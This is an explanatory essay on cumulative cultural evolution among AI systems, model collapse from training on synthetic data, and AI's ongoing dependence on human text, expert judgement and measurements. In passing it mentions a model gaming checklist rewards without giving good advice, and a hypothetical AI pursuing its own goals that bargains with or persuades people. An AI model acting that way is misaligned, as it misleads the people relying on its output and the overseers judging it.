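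Pope accepts that AI progress could become very fast if AI systems did a growing share of AI research, or if they collected new data that gave them useful abilities, for example by running a rapid series of biology experiments. He expects either to produce a smaller jump than culture gave people. Yet both resemble what people did with culture when they worked out better ways to teach and produced better material to teach from. If thousands of fast copies of an AI system could do a researcher's job, progress might speed up enormously even without the mechanism Pope rules out.

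*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the dispute by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, begins with autonomous learning, in which a system keeps improving by working things out for itself. People and DeepMind's game-playing programs could do this, but the language models of 2023 mostly could not. As models gain this ability, the human example becomes more relevant to AI, regardless of evolution's peculiarities.

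### How one AI can pass on what it has learned

Copying a model's weights is the most faithful way to pass on what it has learned. The copy is exact, so nothing is lost however many times it is repeated, and it transfers far more, far faster, than a person can learn from a teacher. But the weights work only in a model of the same design. Copying also doesn't combine what different models have learned. If a developer trains one copy further in chemistry and another in law, neither has what the other learned, and simply averaging their weights may damage both sets of knowledge.

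Distillation can carry knowledge between models of different designs. A "student" model trains to match the probabilities that a "teacher" model gives to each possible next token:

loss = −Σ q log p

Here q is the teacher's probability for a token, p is the student's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The teacher's probabilities give the student more information than ordinary text, which shows only the word its writer chose at each point. They also show which other words would have fitted and how well. Pope compares human culture to distillation, because each generation gives the next better material to learn from.

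Developers can also have the teacher write synthetic data, such as worked solutions or explanations, and train the student on it as they would on human text. The student can then learn from several teachers without access to their probabilities. Yue and colleagues found that such training can extend the range of problems a smaller model can solve. But repeated training on synthetic text can degrade a model. The text also leaves out whatever the teacher does without writing it down, so tacit knowledge is a problem for AI teachers as well as human ones.

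Agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps, can also share knowledge without any further training, by leaving notes and computer programs for each other. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes libraries of tools that agents create, choose, refine and reuse. Each tool consists of a description in words, working code and instructions for calling it. The survey writes the growth of a library as:

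T(t+1) = Φ(T(t), τ(t), r(t))

T(t) is the library of tools at step t, and Φ is the process that updates it based on what the agents did (τ) and how well it worked (r). The survey calls this a ratchet because useful tools stay in the library, and it warns that a dangerous tool may stay for the same reason. A larger library doesn't always make agents more capable, because they have to find the right tool among thousands and old code often stops working when other software changes.

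Notes survive a change of model, and people can usually read them. They can also give a model a memory between conversations, if software saves them and later adds the relevant ones to the model's input. In the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, a record of earlier reasoning helped considerably, at least within a single game. But a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and a later model has to recognize which notes matter.

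Developers could move the contents of notes into a model's weights through further training. This is hard because models are bad at retaining rarely mentioned facts, and new training can overwrite older knowledge. A discovery made in one conversation might have to appear in the training data in many different wordings before other copies of the model could recall it reliably.

### What would count as a ratchet

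Passing knowledge on is not enough for cumulative culture, because the knowledge also has to improve repeatedly. If AI systems are to gain from having a culture, a series of them should also do better than one system with the same amount of practice. Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, wrote this test as an inequality, given here in simpler notation:

R(generation G, after T steps) > R(single learner, after G × T steps)

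For knowledge to count as building up across generations, five generations with a million steps of experience each would have to end up scoring higher on tasks than one learner with five million steps.

The experiments used small reinforcement learning agents, not language models, on three tasks. In one, agents had to predict a hidden sequence of digits. In another, they had to visit goals in the right order on a 7-by-7 grid while seeing only a small patch in front of them. In the third, they had to find a short route through a set of cities without knowing where all of them were. At first, each new agent could watch the best agent of the previous generation, but it could do so less and less often until it had to act alone. The best new agent then became the example for the next generation.

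In one version of the experiment, the agents adapted while their weights stayed fixed, so knowledge built up only in their working memory. Cook and colleagues had first trained the agents alongside a demonstrator that sometimes made mistakes. Agents came to rely on copying and improved less over the generations if the demonstrator was too accurate, and never learned to make use of others if it was too random. With a suitable demonstrator, successive generations beat single learners on the digits and the grid. They also found shorter and shorter routes between the cities, but there is no fair comparison for that task because the single learner meant to have the same total experience failed to learn it.

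In another version, every generation trained from random weights and could watch the previous generation. On the digits, agents that had learned from one earlier generation did better than a single learner that had trained for the length of five generations. On the routes, two generations were enough to beat such a learner, but later generations added less.

A single learner got less from the same experience than successive generations did. Cook and colleagues think it settled too early on what it had learned first, whereas each new generation started afresh and could still watch the old one. Resetting part of the single learner's network also helped, and combining resets with generations helped most. Some of the benefit of generations therefore comes from forgetting, which a developer can bring about in a single system.

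This is good evidence that machines can have a ratchet. But the tasks have a fixed best answer, so the agents' progress is more like that of the homing pigeons than that of the Inuit kayak makers.

### Groups of language models

Language models can pass on advice in words, which makes them more like people than Cook's agents are. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had groups of 12 agents play a game about generosity. Each agent started with 10 units of a resource. In each of 12 rounds, agents met in pairs, and one agent in each pair could give some of its units to the other, who received twice as many. The giver saw how the receiver had recently treated others. No two agents met twice, so an agent could benefit from giving only through its reputation. After each game, the richer half survived, and six new agents received the survivors' strategies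 and scores before writing their own strategies. Each run lasted 10 generations, and there were five runs for each of three language models.

If every agent always gave everything, the average would reach 30,720 units. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more cooperative in three of their five runs. In those three, the first generation gave away an average of at least 50 percent of what it had, compared with 44 and 47 percent in the other two. Gemini 1.5 Flash groups sometimes improved for a while and then collapsed, and GPT-4o's results fell slightly in all five runs.

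The strategies also became longer and more detailed, but complexity is a poor measure of progress because a tradition can also accumulate rules that do nothing. By the tenth generation, one Claude agent planned to give more in the last 14 percent of rounds, but it could never apply this rule because the agents did not know how long the game would last.

The improvement might not have come from selection. If Claude tended to make any strategy a little more generous whenever it rewrote one, generosity would rise even if the survivors were chosen at random. Vallinder and Hughes could not rule this out, and new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they learned from. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) addresses this problem by adding a condition without selection. Its agents also don't know the rules of the market, so they can't plan a strategy for it.

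Groups of AI agents can develop a culture that doesn't improve at all. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeatedly paired up 24 agents and had each choose one of ten letters as a name. A pair scored points if its choices matched and lost points if they did not. The agents remembered their last five rounds and did not know they belonged to a larger group. With three of the four language models tested, all the agents were using the same name by about round 15.

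Groups settled on some names more often than others, even when individual agents had shown no preference at the start. The group's preference emerged from the way agents responded to their successes and failures. Once a group had agreed on a name, it kept it indefinitely unless the researchers added enough agents that always used another. A ratchet requires this kind of retention, but the names were letters, none better than another, so the groups had nothing to improve. The result also suggests that groups of AIs could settle on a bad practice that none of them would have chosen alone.

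A language is a more useful test because it can be better or worse for a task. In *GlossoGen*, Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues (2026) invented an alien patient so that models could not rely on medical knowledge. One agent could see and treat the patient, and another had the treatment instructions, which changed every round. They had to exchange messages, and each character used one second of the available time. The researchers compared limits of 2,000 and 150 characters over 15 rounds, and let some pairs discuss their performance between rounds.

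Under the tight limit, pairs that could hold these discussions developed compressed languages that people could not understand. The languages' perplexity, measured with an English language model, averaged about 1,700, compared with 320 for pairs with plenty of time and no discussions. The languages had a kind of grammar, since agents could form and understand combinations they had never used. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 invented such languages consistently, while Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B did not.

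The researchers then replaced one agent with a newcomer that saw some earlier messages and the actions that went with them, but not the discussions in which the others had agreed on meanings. Newcomers learned the language and asked about words they could not work out. Even the weaker models could learn a language that they had failed to invent.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues conclude that language models have the potential for cumulative cultural evolution, which they say only humans had shown before. The pigeons are a reason to doubt that only humans had shown it. As for language models, learning an existing language is transmission, but cumulative evolution also requires the learners to improve the language and pass on the improvement.

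*TerraLingua* (2026) reports that agents in a simulated world produced artifacts, built on earlier ones in long lineages, and formed institutions. This happened only under certain conditions, including environmental pressure, limits on each agent's cognitive abilities, and artifacts that all agents could share. Under other conditions, the societies collapsed or stopped building on earlier work. Making the agents more intelligent or more numerous was not enough on its own. If this holds outside the simulation, a company could run a million copies of a model and get no cumulative culture unless the copies had a good way to share and build on each other's work.

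Zhuang (2025), in *The Ratchet Effect in Silico*, tried to get language models to accumulate a measurable skill, solving mathematics problems. Small models with 1 to 4 billion weights proposed solutions, checked each other's, saved the approved ones in a shared memory, and then trained on them. Their scores rose by 8.8 to 18.9 points on average and came closer to those of models with more than 70 billion weights. When Zhuang removed parts of the system, checking by other models proved to matter most. The results come from a single-author preprint and need confirmation. It is also easier to improve on the original models than on one model given the same total practice. The finding about checking is plausible, though, because without it the models could save wrong answers and then all train on them.

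In these experiments, groups of language models either built up strategies, names and languages for invented situations or learned to solve problems that people could already solve. The experiments show that parts of a cultural ratchet work, but not that AI systems can add to human knowledge generation after generation. Formal mathematics may be the best place to look for that, because software can check each proof before other systems build on it.

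### Whether copies are too alike

A population of people contains many different minds, while a million copies of one model have the same weights. In Henrich's model, progress depends on occasional lucky attempts, so it matters how much the attempts differ. Suppose that the quality of attempts follows a bell curve. The average lead of the best of N attempts over a typical one is then:

lead = σ × √(1 − ρ) × m(N)

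Here σ is the spread in quality, ρ is the correlation between attempts, and m(N) is the average maximum of N independent draws from a standard bell curve. For 1,000 draws, m is about 3.24. If the attempts are independent, the best is about 3.24σ better than the average attempt. If their correlation is 0.9, the best is only about 1.02σ better, about the same as the best of four independent attempts. The 0.9 is only an illustration, but a huge number of copies may add little if they all think of nearly the same thing.

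Some evidence suggests that AI agents narrow their search early. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026) compared them with people who had competed on Kaggle, a website where contestants build programs that make predictions from data. Both groups tried fewer new approaches as they went on, but the agents settled more quickly on refining what they already had. This did not clearly hurt their results, since the correlation between an attempt's novelty and its score was close to zero for the agents and slightly negative for people. But the scores measured only success at the task in hand, and an unusual approach that scores poorly on one problem may still be useful to someone working on another later.

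More communication can make the problem worse. Vallinder and Hughes describe an experiment by Perez and colleagues in which language models passed stories to each other. The stories became more alike when the network had more connections. Exact copying also prevents errors that happen to improve on the original. An exact copy of Reimer's kayak rudder, for example, would have been no better than the first one.

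Developers can add variety in several ways. Vallinder and Hughes relied only on a sampling temperature of 0.8, so all the variety in the first generation came from chance in word choice. Zhuang combined different models, and Levy suggested that AIs might draw on the diversity of people. Even copies with identical weights will have different things to suggest if they read different archives, work in different laboratories and keep separate notes. They would need to work apart long enough to follow up their own ideas, then compare results before the notes are lost.

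## Whether AI systems keep needing new human work

AI developers depend on people for four things, some of which could become unnecessary sooner than others. People report new events and discoveries, and Levy pointed out that any library goes out of date without such reports. They judge models' answers and write examples of skilled work. Their differences keep the training corpus varied. They also measure the world, though a thermometer or a satellite can do that without anyone writing about it.

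### Training on the output of earlier models

Researchers have studied the need for variety most closely, because models now write some of the text that later models may train on. Model collapse is the loss of variety and accuracy when models train repeatedly on the output of earlier ones.

A bell curve is enough to demonstrate it. A program records the heights of n people and fits a bell curve by calculating their average and their variance (the average squared distance from the average). It then discards the real heights, draws n imaginary ones from the curve, fits a new curve to those, and repeats. The simplest formula makes the variance slightly too small, because any sample lies closer to its own average than to the true one. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, give the expected shrinkage in one fit as (n − 1)/n. After k refits:

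expected variance = original variance × (1 − 1/n)^k

With 100 heights in each sample, about 37 percent of the variance remains after 100 refits (0.99¹⁰⁰).

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) used a corrected formula that keeps the expected variance constant, and proved that the variance still eventually shrinks to zero. This happens because random changes in variance multiply. A variance that rises by half and then falls by half ends at 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of its starting value. The average stays constant because a few runs with very large variance offset the shrinkage in nearly all the others. With samples of 100, a typical run has about 36 percent of its variance left after 100 refits.

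Larger samples delay the collapse. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, found that the number of generations it takes grows roughly in proportion to n. They also studied a very simple language model that learns only how often each word occurs. If a word appears λ times in the original text, its chance of surviving k generations is:

chance of survival ≥ 1 − e^(−λ/k)

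Over ten generations, this guarantees a survival chance above 99.99 percent for a word that appeared 100 times, but only about 10 percent for a word that appeared once. Collapse therefore threatens rarely mentioned knowledge first.

Shumailov and colleagues also tested a real language model, Meta's small OPT-125m. They trained it further on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new generation on text from the one before. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Later generations produced more text to which the original model assigned high probability, along with some errors it would never have made. When the researchers kept a random tenth of the original data in each round of training, performance fell only slightly.

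Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, object that developers don't throw away the old internet when they train a new model. They trained small language models on children's stories, then had each model write as many new stories as the original collection held. When the new stories replaced the old ones, the loss on test stories rose over the generations. When the researchers added the new stories to everything they already had, the loss stayed level or fell. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so even the "real" data was synthetic.)

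They explain the difference with a simpler model that fits a straight-line relationship. If E is the error after training on the original data, then after k generations:

error if new data replaces old = E × k

error if data accumulates ≤ E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) ≈ 1.64E

By the tenth generation, new text makes up only a tenth of the accumulated total, and the extra error it causes is about a hundredth of E. But even when the original data was kept, programs that generated pictures of faces still got slowly worse as data accumulated, and they stopped drawing details such as glasses.

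Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, argue that mixing in real data is not enough. In their mathematical setting, synthetic data adds an error that doesn't go away however much data the developer collects:

extra error ≈ p² × c

The researchers say that even 1 percent of synthetic data can stop further data from helping. The extra error is p²c, where p is the synthetic share of the data and c measures how far the synthetic data differs from the real data. At 1 percent, the extra error is 0.0001c, compared with 0.25c when half the data is synthetic. A developer might never notice such a small error, so the result is less alarming than the word "collapse" suggests.

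Part of the dispute is about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers, ranging from any loss of performance to error that grows without limit. They conclude that catastrophe is unlikely under realistic conditions, but that models will lose some rare material.

Fresh human data also helps even if nobody can tell which data is human. Turgeman and Tirer mixed unlabelled real samples into every new batch and kept all the earlier data. They proved that a bell curve fitted to this data approaches the true one as long as the real share of each batch stays above some fixed level, however small. Convergence is slower if more than half of each batch is synthetic. Real text is more complicated than a bell curve. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) also constructs artificial cases in which collapse happens arbitrarily fast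 even though data accumulates.

### How developers use synthetic text

Developers now deliberately train language models on synthetic text. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) call it "a standard component" of training in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*. They generated more than a trillion tokens just to compare ways of rephrasing web pages. According to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, Nvidia rephrased about 2 trillion tokens of web text for one dataset, and the Chinese company Z.ai generated 500 billion tokens of reasoning for its GLM-4.5 models.

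Rephrasing can turn a rambling page into a clear explanation or a set of questions and answers. Datology AI, which sells this kind of service, says models with 8 billion weights scored 5.1 percentage points higher when trained on its rephrased pages than when trained on Cosmopedia, a collection of texts written by a language model (The Decoder, *Reformulating web documents into synthetic data addresses the growing limits of AI*). The figure needs independent confirmation. Rephrasing plausibly helps, since models recall a fact better after seeing it in several wordings, but the facts still come from the original page or from what the rephrasing model learned in training.

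Training on a model's own output can add something new if the output is checked. In the bell-curve example, nothing compares the imaginary heights with real people, so errors accumulate. AlphaGo Zero trained entirely on its own games and kept improving because the rules of Go determined who had won. Developers can similarly discard generated programs that fail their tests. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites evidence that checked synthetic data can be much better than unchecked data, and in some settings better than the full human-written dataset. Good checks therefore reduce the need for human examples. A history essay has no comparable test, and a model that judges essays may share the writer's mistakes.

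### When public human text runs out

In the 2024 version of their paper, Villalobos and colleagues predicted that if trends continued, training datasets would grow as large as the whole stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. Epoch AI, the research institute that published the forecast, put the usable stock at about 300 trillion tokens. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in April 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, one of the largest totals any developer has disclosed. That was 2.4 times as many as Meta had used for Llama 3 a year earlier. If datasets kept growing at that rate, they would reach 300 trillion tokens after:

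log(300/36) / log(2.4) ≈ 2.4 years

This would happen in the autumn of 2027, well within the forecast. But the leading companies keep the size of their datasets secret, and Qwen3's total already included synthetic text, so outsiders can't tell how much human text remains unused.

Running out of new human text would not stop progress suddenly. Developers can train on the same text about four times with little loss compared with new text, though further repetition helps less. They have also moved much of their effort to reinforcement learning. The forecast is about the total amount of text, which matters little for keeping models up to date. For that purpose, one accurate article about a new drug is more useful than a million more pages of basic information about drugs.

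### Fewer public questions and more closed websites

People may publish less of this new information if they can ask a chatbot instead of each other. Programmers asked about 200,000 questions a month on the website Stack Overflow at its height in the mid-2010s, but a few thousand a month by the end of 2025. ChatGPT can't be the only cause, because the decline began years before its release in November 2022. Users had long complained about strict moderators, and earlier answers covered many common problems.

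Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs tried to isolate the effect of ChatGPT in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024). They compared Stack Overflow with similar Russian and Chinese websites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where early versions of ChatGPT were less useful. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25 percent relative to these sites. Posts by experienced users fell about as much as those by beginners, so the decline went beyond easy questions. The comparison covers only those six months, so it can't explain the whole decline since then.

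The knowledge may still exist but be kept private. When a programmer and a coding assistant find a way around a fault in new software, the solution stays in the programmer's files and perhaps in the AI company's records. The assistant can often check the solution without an expert by running the program. But other companies' models can't learn from the exchange the way they could from a public answer. Shumailov and colleagues expected records of people's real interactions with models to become more valuable, and suggested that companies that started early would have an advantage.

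Wikipedia has lost readers too, though far fewer. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs it, reported that human page views over several months were about 8 percent lower than in the same period of 2024, after excluding bots that imitated people. The foundation attributed the decline to AI and social media changing how people look for information, but the figures alone don't show the cause.

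Two other studies offer evidence about the cause. In *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025), Liang Lyu and colleagues found that, among new, popular articles, those ChatGPT could imitate well lost more views and edits after its release than the others did. The Pew Research Center found that Americans clicked on an ordinary result in 8 percent of Google searches that showed an AI summary and 15 percent of those that didn't. The searches may have differed in other ways, since Google shows summaries more often for some kinds of question. If fewer people visit Wikipedia, fewer may become editors, and AI companies would lose one of their best sources.

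Website owners are also restricting AI companies' access. They can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away from some or all of their pages. In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues examined 14,000 websites that supply widely used training datasets. Within a year, these restrictions came to cover at least 5 percent of the text in C4, one of the datasets, and more than 28 percent of the text from its most actively maintained sources. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers.

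Crawlers can ignore robots.txt, and blocking them now doesn't remove the copies companies already have. The restrictions therefore affect new text more than old, and they favour companies that can pay. In 2024, Google agreed to pay the discussion website Reddit a reported $60 million a year for access to its posts. Both companies evidently expected people's future conversations to be valuable, since Google could already have collected the old ones.

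### Paying for expert judgement

AI companies also pay people to produce data the companies can't find online. In the early days of chatbots, much of this work was ranking answers, and many of the workers had no special training. Companies now hire doctors, lawyers, programmers and scientists to write difficult tasks and explain what a good answer would include. Mercor, one of several firms that recruit such experts for AI companies, said in October 2025 that it was paying them more than $1.5 million a day, which is over $500 million a year.

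Developers can now get more use out of an expert's work. In HealthBench, a test that OpenAI published in 2025, 262 doctors wrote more than 48,000 criteria for judging answers to 5,000 medical conversations. One criterion might be that the answer tells the user to call an ambulance. A language model checks each answer against the criteria, so the doctors don't have to read every new answer. Developers can also use similar checklists to set rewards in reinforcement learning, though a model may then learn to satisfy the checklist without giving good advice.

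Rising spending shows that experts still know things that the best models have not learned. It does not show that models are becoming more dependent on experts, because companies buy more of anything that earns them money. Once a model performs an ordinary task well, its developer stops paying for easy examples and looks for harder ones. Developers may therefore need the judgement of fewer, more specialized people even as spending rises.

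People will also have to say what they want. A model can predict whether patients would accept a painful treatment for a small chance of recovery, but only asking the patients or watching what they choose can correct a wrong prediction. An AI built to serve people would need this information for as long as their wishes changed, while one pursuing its own goals would need it only to bargain with people, persuade them or sell them something.

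### New measurements

Some of the best training data consists of measurements. DeepMind trained AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, on about 170,000 structures that scientists had determined in laboratories over roughly 50 years. AI weather programs learn from decades of observations by satellites, balloons and ground stations. Each new forecast also needs recent observations, because a program can't work out exactly where a storm is this morning from older data alone.

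People built these instruments and maintain most of them, but they don't have to interpret each reading before a model can use it. GPT-5 similarly received results from Ginkgo's robots that nobody had written up in a paper. As laboratories and factories automate, AI systems will get more of their new information this way. They will still depend on hardware, so they will face the same limits as any system that has to act in the physical world.

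News is harder to automate. A model can read election results or company accounts as soon as they appear in a database, but to find out why a minister resigned, somebody has to talk to the people involved, and those people have to trust whoever is asking. AI systems can conduct interviews, but they would still rely on people for the answers. This reliance could shrink in an unwelcome way if AI systems ran more companies and government offices, because more of the important decisions would then be in their own records.

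### Variety in human culture

Heavy use of AI might also reduce the variety of what people themselves produce. In *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) use a version of Henrich's model to argue that this loss of variety could slow cultural evolution. In their version, learners usually fall short of the skilled person they copy by an amount α, and their results vary by an amount β.

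The researchers compare people who use AI as a complement, for suggestions, with people who use it as a substitute and let it do most of the work. Both kinds of use reduce errors in copying and make the results more alike, but substitution does more of both. If all N members of a population can copy the best person, the best result improves in each generation by an average of:

gain = β × (ln N + 0.58) − α

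The table uses the cuts in α and β from the paper's main example. The population of 1,000 and the starting values of α = 5 and β = 1 are only illustrations.

| | α | β | Typical learner, compared with the previous best | Gain in the best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5 | 1 | −4.6 | +2.5 |
| AI as a complement | 4 | 0.95 | −3.7 | +3.1 |
| AI as a substitute | 2.5 | 0.5 | −2.3 | +1.2 |

A typical person does best by letting AI do the work, but the population then improves half as fast as it would without AI. In simulations, the population that used AI as a complement took 18 generations to overtake the one that used it as a substitute.

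People in the model also imitate the habits of others who are doing well. Because substitution gives better results at first, it spreads until everyone uses it. Dividing people into groups can prevent this if they learn mostly within their own group. A group that uses AI as a complement then has time to pull ahead, and other groups copy it. In one simulation of three groups, this happened when 85 percent of interactions were within a group. Another set of runs required more than 90 percent.

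These results depend heavily on the assumed numbers. In the table's example, substitution would speed up progress compared with using no AI if it still halved α but cut β by less than a third. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their model lacks strong empirical support. They also note that people might go through rounds of learning faster with AI, which the model leaves out, and that culture could then reach a very high level before its progress stalled.

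Experiments support the assumption that AI makes people's work more alike. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) asked about 300 people to write very short stories, and offered some of them ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as better on average, especially those by less creative writers, but these stories resembled each other more. In a brainstorming study that Lennart Meincke and colleagues reanalysed in 2025, participants invented a toy using a brick and a fan. Nine people who had used ChatGPT gave their toy the same name, "Build-a-Breeze Castle", independently of each other.

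How much AI help makes people's writing more alike depends on the model. Vishakh Padmakumar and He He (2023) had people write essays with the original GPT-3, with a version OpenAI trained further on human feedback, or with no AI. Only the version trained on feedback made the essays significantly more alike. Most of the similarity came from text the model supplied, while the parts people wrote themselves stayed about as varied as before. This suggests developers could reduce the effect by changing how they train models.

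AI may also push different cultures towards the same writing style. In a 2025 experiment, Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha had Indian and American participants write about subjects such as food and festivals. With suggestions from an AI, the Indian participants' writing became more like the Americans'. If people stop describing a local custom in their own way, it is less likely to appear in future training data, even if they still practise it.

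These experiments lasted minutes or hours, so they can't show whether culture will accumulate more slowly over generations. The game of Go provides a longer record, which suggests that AI can help people innovate. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021. After programs began to beat the best humans, players made better decisions and tried new moves more often. The programs had found good moves outside human tradition, which gave players new ideas to develop. A chatbot that suggests the most typical plot for a story gives writers far fewer new ideas.

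### Which needs are shrinking

AI systems need fewer human examples each year for tasks that software can check, such as programming and formal mathematics. They also need less new human text in bulk, because developers can keep the text they have, rephrase it and add checked synthetic data. Rare knowledge is an exception, because rephrasing cannot recover a plant remedy that was never in the corpus, and a model that loses a remedy through repeated training can relearn it only from the original record.

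AI systems need new observations as much as ever, although instruments can supply more of them. AI systems also rely on people to report what only people have seen, and to judge work in fields where experts disagree or results take years. These needs give people some bargaining power, but only over AI systems that can't get the same information elsewhere, and only if the people who have it act together. For example, publishers can refuse to license their archives, but their readers may still describe the news to chatbots.
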